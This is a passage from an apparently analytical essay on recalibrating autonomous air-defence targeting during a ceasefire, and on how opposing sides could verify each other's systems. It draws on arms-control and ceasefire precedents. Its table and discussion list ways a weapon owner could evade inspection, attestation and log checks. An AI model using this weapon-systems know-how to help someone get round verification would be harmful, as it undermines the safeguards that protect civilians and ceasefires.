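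The first stage can't prove that a system is safe enough to fire unsupervised. At best, it supports the claim that the wrongful-shot rate is below one in 1,000. If operators then stop 95% of wrong shots, the combined limit is one in 20,000, which is close to the Patriot's rate per sortie in 2003. With 10,000 objects a month, that still allows up to one wrongful engagement every two months. This assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the computer's, but a crew that trusts the computer's score will often make the same mistakes. The true rate may be far lower, but the first stage can't show that.

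Much of the safety in the third stage therefore has to come from narrow definitions of permitted targets. A rule that permits automatic fire only at objects faster than a kilometre a second excludes every airliner, helicopter and light drone, and engineers can check it against millions of recorded tracks. No such rule separates a slow attack drone from a small propeller aircraft. Automatic fire at slow drones should probably wait until the parties have closed a zone to all other aircraft, and even then a lost survey drone might fly in. People can also extend a permission beyond its original purpose, which Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". They cite Project Maven, an American video-analysis tool that operators later used for targeting. A crew with a reliable automatic mode for missiles might similarly start using it for drones.

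A system should go back a stage after a wrongful engagement, a near miss, an IFF fault, the loss of the friendly-flight list, or the arrival of a kind of aircraft that the trial did not cover. It should also go back a stage after a software update, until testers have repeated the relevant trials. Going back a stage should not require proof that the model was at fault, since the crew can investigate once a person is approving each shot.

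Switching back to a war footing needs its own conditions. After a confirmed hit or a detected mass launch, the area commander could have permission to restore the complete wartime version for a few hours. One operator's suspicion should not be enough, because months of raids may have shaped it. The permission should expire unless the commander renews it, and crews should practise switching in both directions.

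### Checking an opponent's system

All these tests help a force trust its own weapons, but an opponent or a monitoring mission can't run them on software the owner keeps secret. There seems to be no public case of opposing armies verifying each other's targeting software, so the precedents come from other weapons.

| Method | What it can establish | How the owner could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
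| Inspection of software | Which program and settings were present during the visit | Change them after the inspectors leave |
| Cryptographic attestation | That a particular computer reports an agreed version | Connect the launcher to another computer |
| Logs held by a third party | That nobody rewrote the record after an incident | Record false or incomplete data from the start |
| Observable limits | Where launchers are, whether they are loaded and whether radars transmit | Hide equipment or move it back, which takes time and may be visible |

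Inspecting an autonomous defence system would reveal its weaknesses as well as its settings. Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. Under the 2010 New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. British and Norwegian researchers went further with a prototype "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead's radiation but shows only a red or green light. The owner fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged the light. To reduce both fears, the two sides can build several copies together and choose some at random to take apart. Inspection results for a defence system could go out of date much faster than those for a warhead, though, because a crew can change a threshold in minutes.

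**Cryptographic attestation** could make the check continuous. A secure chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a secret key. The monitor compares the hash with the one both sides have agreed on. Both sides would have to trust the chip, even though one of them controls it. If the hash covers only a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, an opponent can hash all 101 possible values and work out which one is in use, so the owner has to include a long random number in the hashed data. Attestation shows which version of the software is running, but not whether that version is safe. It also doesn't cover the radar data, the list of friendly flights or the crew's orders.

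**Logs** are technically easier to verify. Every hour, each battery could send a monitoring mission the hash of its latest records and keep the records themselves. After a disputed shot, it would hand over the records for that hour, and the mission could use the hash to check that nobody had altered them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a related method in nuclear plants, where its surveillance cameras authenticate their images so that inspectors can detect tampering. But a battery's sensors and clocks belong to the side under suspicion, so the mission would still need its own radar or witnesses to notice an aircraft missing from the records. Logs would mainly help two governments that both want to establish that a wrong shot was an accident.

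**Observable limits** have the best record in ceasefires. The 1974 disengagement agreement between Israel and Syria kept each side's surface-to-air missiles at least 25 kilometres from the line. UN observers inspected the restricted areas about every two weeks with officers from the side being inspected, although both sides at times limited where the observers could go. Missiles too close to the line were a visible violation, so nobody had to know how their operators would classify an aircraft. The arrangement worked for decades, but the Syrian civil war disrupted it and Israeli troops entered the buffer zone in December 2024.

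A 2018 military agreement between North and South Korea created no-fly zones along the demarcation line and required covers on the barrels of coastal guns. It also set out a sequence of warnings, including warning shots, that had to come before either side used force. These warnings give a misidentified pilot time to respond, but an automatic weapon that treats a warning shot as an attack would defeat their purpose. Each side also withdrew 11 guard posts from the Demilitarized Zone and inspected the other's sites. The inspections succeeded, but the agreement still collapsed in 2023 and 2024 as relations worsened.

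Radar use is easy to detect but harder to prove. In 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of pointing its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and both governments published videos. They later agreed on ways to avoid a repeat without settling what had happened. If two partners of the United States could not agree on a radar signal, former enemies will need a receiver run by a neutral party. A ban on fire-control radar would endanger a battery that needs several seconds to find its target again.

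Nowakowsky reports that the format for the Ukraine talks includes a ceasefire-monitoring group, which would be a natural place to negotiate these limits. Distances, no-fly zones and unloaded launchers are the most realistic starting points. The parties could add logs for incidents, but allies would first need to test attestation among themselves.

### Whether the delay is worth the risk

Many commanders would object that weeks of testing leave troops exposed. Hegseth's November guidance on counter-drone weapons reflects the same concern. According to Vincent, it tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction". The record would be more useful if it also included the wrongful engagements expected from an untested system. The Department of Defense directive is more balanced because it aims to reduce unintended engagements but explicitly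 rejects never firing as a way to do so.

Manual fire during the first stage is enough against a few slow drones, but not against a large raid. If 30 drones arrive within five minutes and one operator has to approve every shot, the operator has ten seconds for each drone. Some will probably get through before the commander can restore the wartime settings. Shelters, dispersed quarters and extra crews reduce the harm, and a force without them has a good case for moving through the stages faster. The European force planned for Ukraine could avoid part of the delay by completing its replay tests and staged flights before it deploys.

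Disclosure is also dangerous because an attacker who knows the threshold can design a drone to stay below it. The parties need not exchange thresholds, threat priors or test recordings. They can exchange distances, flight plans and warning procedures, which protect harmless aircraft only if the other side knows them. Some risk remains, because an attacker can infer from an exclusion zone where there are no launchers, and might infer from the timing of hourly log reports when a battery is out of service.

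Because software settings are easy to reverse, a force can set its own weapons cautiously with less danger if the truce fails. But an enemy that has promised to keep its settings cautious can also reverse them with almost no warning before an attack, so only limits that take longer to undo can give the other side much assurance.

The most persuasive objection to recalibration is that simple fire orders might make it unnecessary. A headquarters can order "weapons hold" or require approval for every shot on the first morning, without any statistics. For a short, local truce, such orders are probably the right choice. Hyatt (2026), in *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*, reports one such truce on 5 December, after strikes had cut the plant's external power line and left it dependent on emergency diesel generators. Repairs like these could be finished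 before engineers had collected enough traffic data to test a new model. Nearby battery crews mainly need to know where the repair teams are and when any aircraft will fly.

In a truce that lasts for months, fire orders leave two problems unsolved. Crews keep the right of self-defence, and the screen still labels a harmless aircraft "90% hostile" when they must decide whether to fire in self-defence. Strict orders also stop correct shots as well as wrong ones, so the missed-attack rate rises while they apply. A headquarters could quickly and cheaply remove the misleading score from the display, but the crew would then lose whatever real evidence it contained. Unannounced drills with the old score, the corrected score and no score would show which display leads to the fewest errors. If the corrected score did no better than no score, the army could keep the fire orders and skip recalibration.
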